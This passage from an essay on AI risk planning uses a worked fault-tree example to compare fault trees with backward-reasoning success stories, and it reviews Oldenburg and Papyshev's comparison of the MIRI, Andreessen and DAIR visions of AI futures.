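Once a tree is complete, the analyst lists the minimal sets of events that are sufficient for disaster. A set is minimal if removing any event would make it no longer sufficient. To prevent the disaster, people have to block at least one event in every set.

Suppose three things could go wrong:

- **D:** a company builds a dangerous system.
- **M:** the company's tests miss the danger, so it releases the system.
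- **T:** somebody steals the system and uses it.

Catastrophe follows if D happens together with either M or T. The minimal sets are {D, M} and {D, T}. People could be safe by preventing D, which is in both sets, or by preventing both M and T. Let the probabilities be 50% for D, 20% for M and 10% for T, with M and T independent of each other once the dangerous system exists:

| What people prevent | Remaining risk |
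|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Missed dangers (M) | 5% |
| Theft (T) | 10% |
| Both M and T | 0% |
| Dangerous systems (D) | 0% |

In a typical success story, the company builds a dangerous system, its tests reveal the danger, and the company repairs it. Reasoning backward, the author recommends better tests. This is good advice, since perfect tests would remove 9 of the 14 percentage points of risk. But the story ends well partly because no thief appears, and in the real world a 5% risk would remain even with perfect tests. The list of minimal sets shows this, because it includes {D, T}, and better tests block neither D nor T.

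Fault trees have almost the opposite weakness, because leaving out a route to disaster makes the world look safer than it is. People could block every set on the list and still die from something that isn't on it. Omissions matter less in a success story, which needs only one route that works, so overlooking others only makes success look harder than it is. Barrett and Baum include branches for "other" causes throughout their tree, which acknowledges that the list is incomplete, but nobody can design a defence against a cause that hasn't been identified.

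A fault tree also doesn't show whether people would do what it recommends. The example includes preventing dangerous systems from being built, but a company two months ahead of its rival has strong reasons to build one. And the defences might obstruct each other, since outside testers need access to the system and every extra person with access makes theft easier. An author who has to write down who does what, and when, is more likely to notice such problems, particularly under scenario scrutiny. The two methods therefore work best together, because a fault tree can reveal dangers that a story has left out, while writing the story can show whether the same people could put all the defences in place.

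Both methods can still miss a common cause, such as a race that makes companies careless about testing and security at once.

### Whose future is it?

An author can avoid all of these errors and still start from an ending that many people don't want. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three visions of AI, using one text for each. MIRI wants humanity to survive, and calls for an international "off switch" for AI development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants growth and abundance, and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and wants those communities to help design it and be able to refuse it.

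Someone reasoning backward from each of these futures would find different factors. A strict licensing law might appear as a cause of success in MIRI's story and as the main danger in Andreessen's. DAIR's support for the law might depend on who issued the licences. Oldenburg and Papyshev think the three also disagree about whose decisions matter: governments and experts working together, entrepreneurs, or the communities that AI affects. The choice of actors in a success story may therefore reflect the author's politics as much as any evidence about who could reduce the risk.

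Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each text treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. They would prefer governments to watch what AI systems actually do, try out policies on a small scale and revise them with broad public participation. This would protect against many of the errors above, since a trial can show that a favourite factor doesn't work. But people can't learn from a catastrophe that kills them. Oldenburg and Papyshev recognise this objection, and answer that governments can treat frightening scenarios as hypotheses to test and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They also note that AI catastrophes might not allow a second chance, and leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. Their approach seems sensible for harms that society can recover from, but too slow to be the only protection against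 those it can't.

One text can't represent a whole movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev don't claim to show how such ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is still useful to an author choosing an ending. Most people want to avoid extinction, whatever else they want, so an author can reduce the problem by aiming for survival and keeping options open. Some of the problem remains, because somebody still has to decide how much growth to give up for a small reduction in risk, and the people who go without that growth may not be the ones who decide.

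An author could also write a separate story for each group's desired future and compare the factors. MIRI's off switch and DAIR's right to refuse both require someone to have the power to stop an AI system that its developer wants to run. This power looks like a promising factor because it would serve two groups with very different aims, though they would probably disagree about who should hold it.
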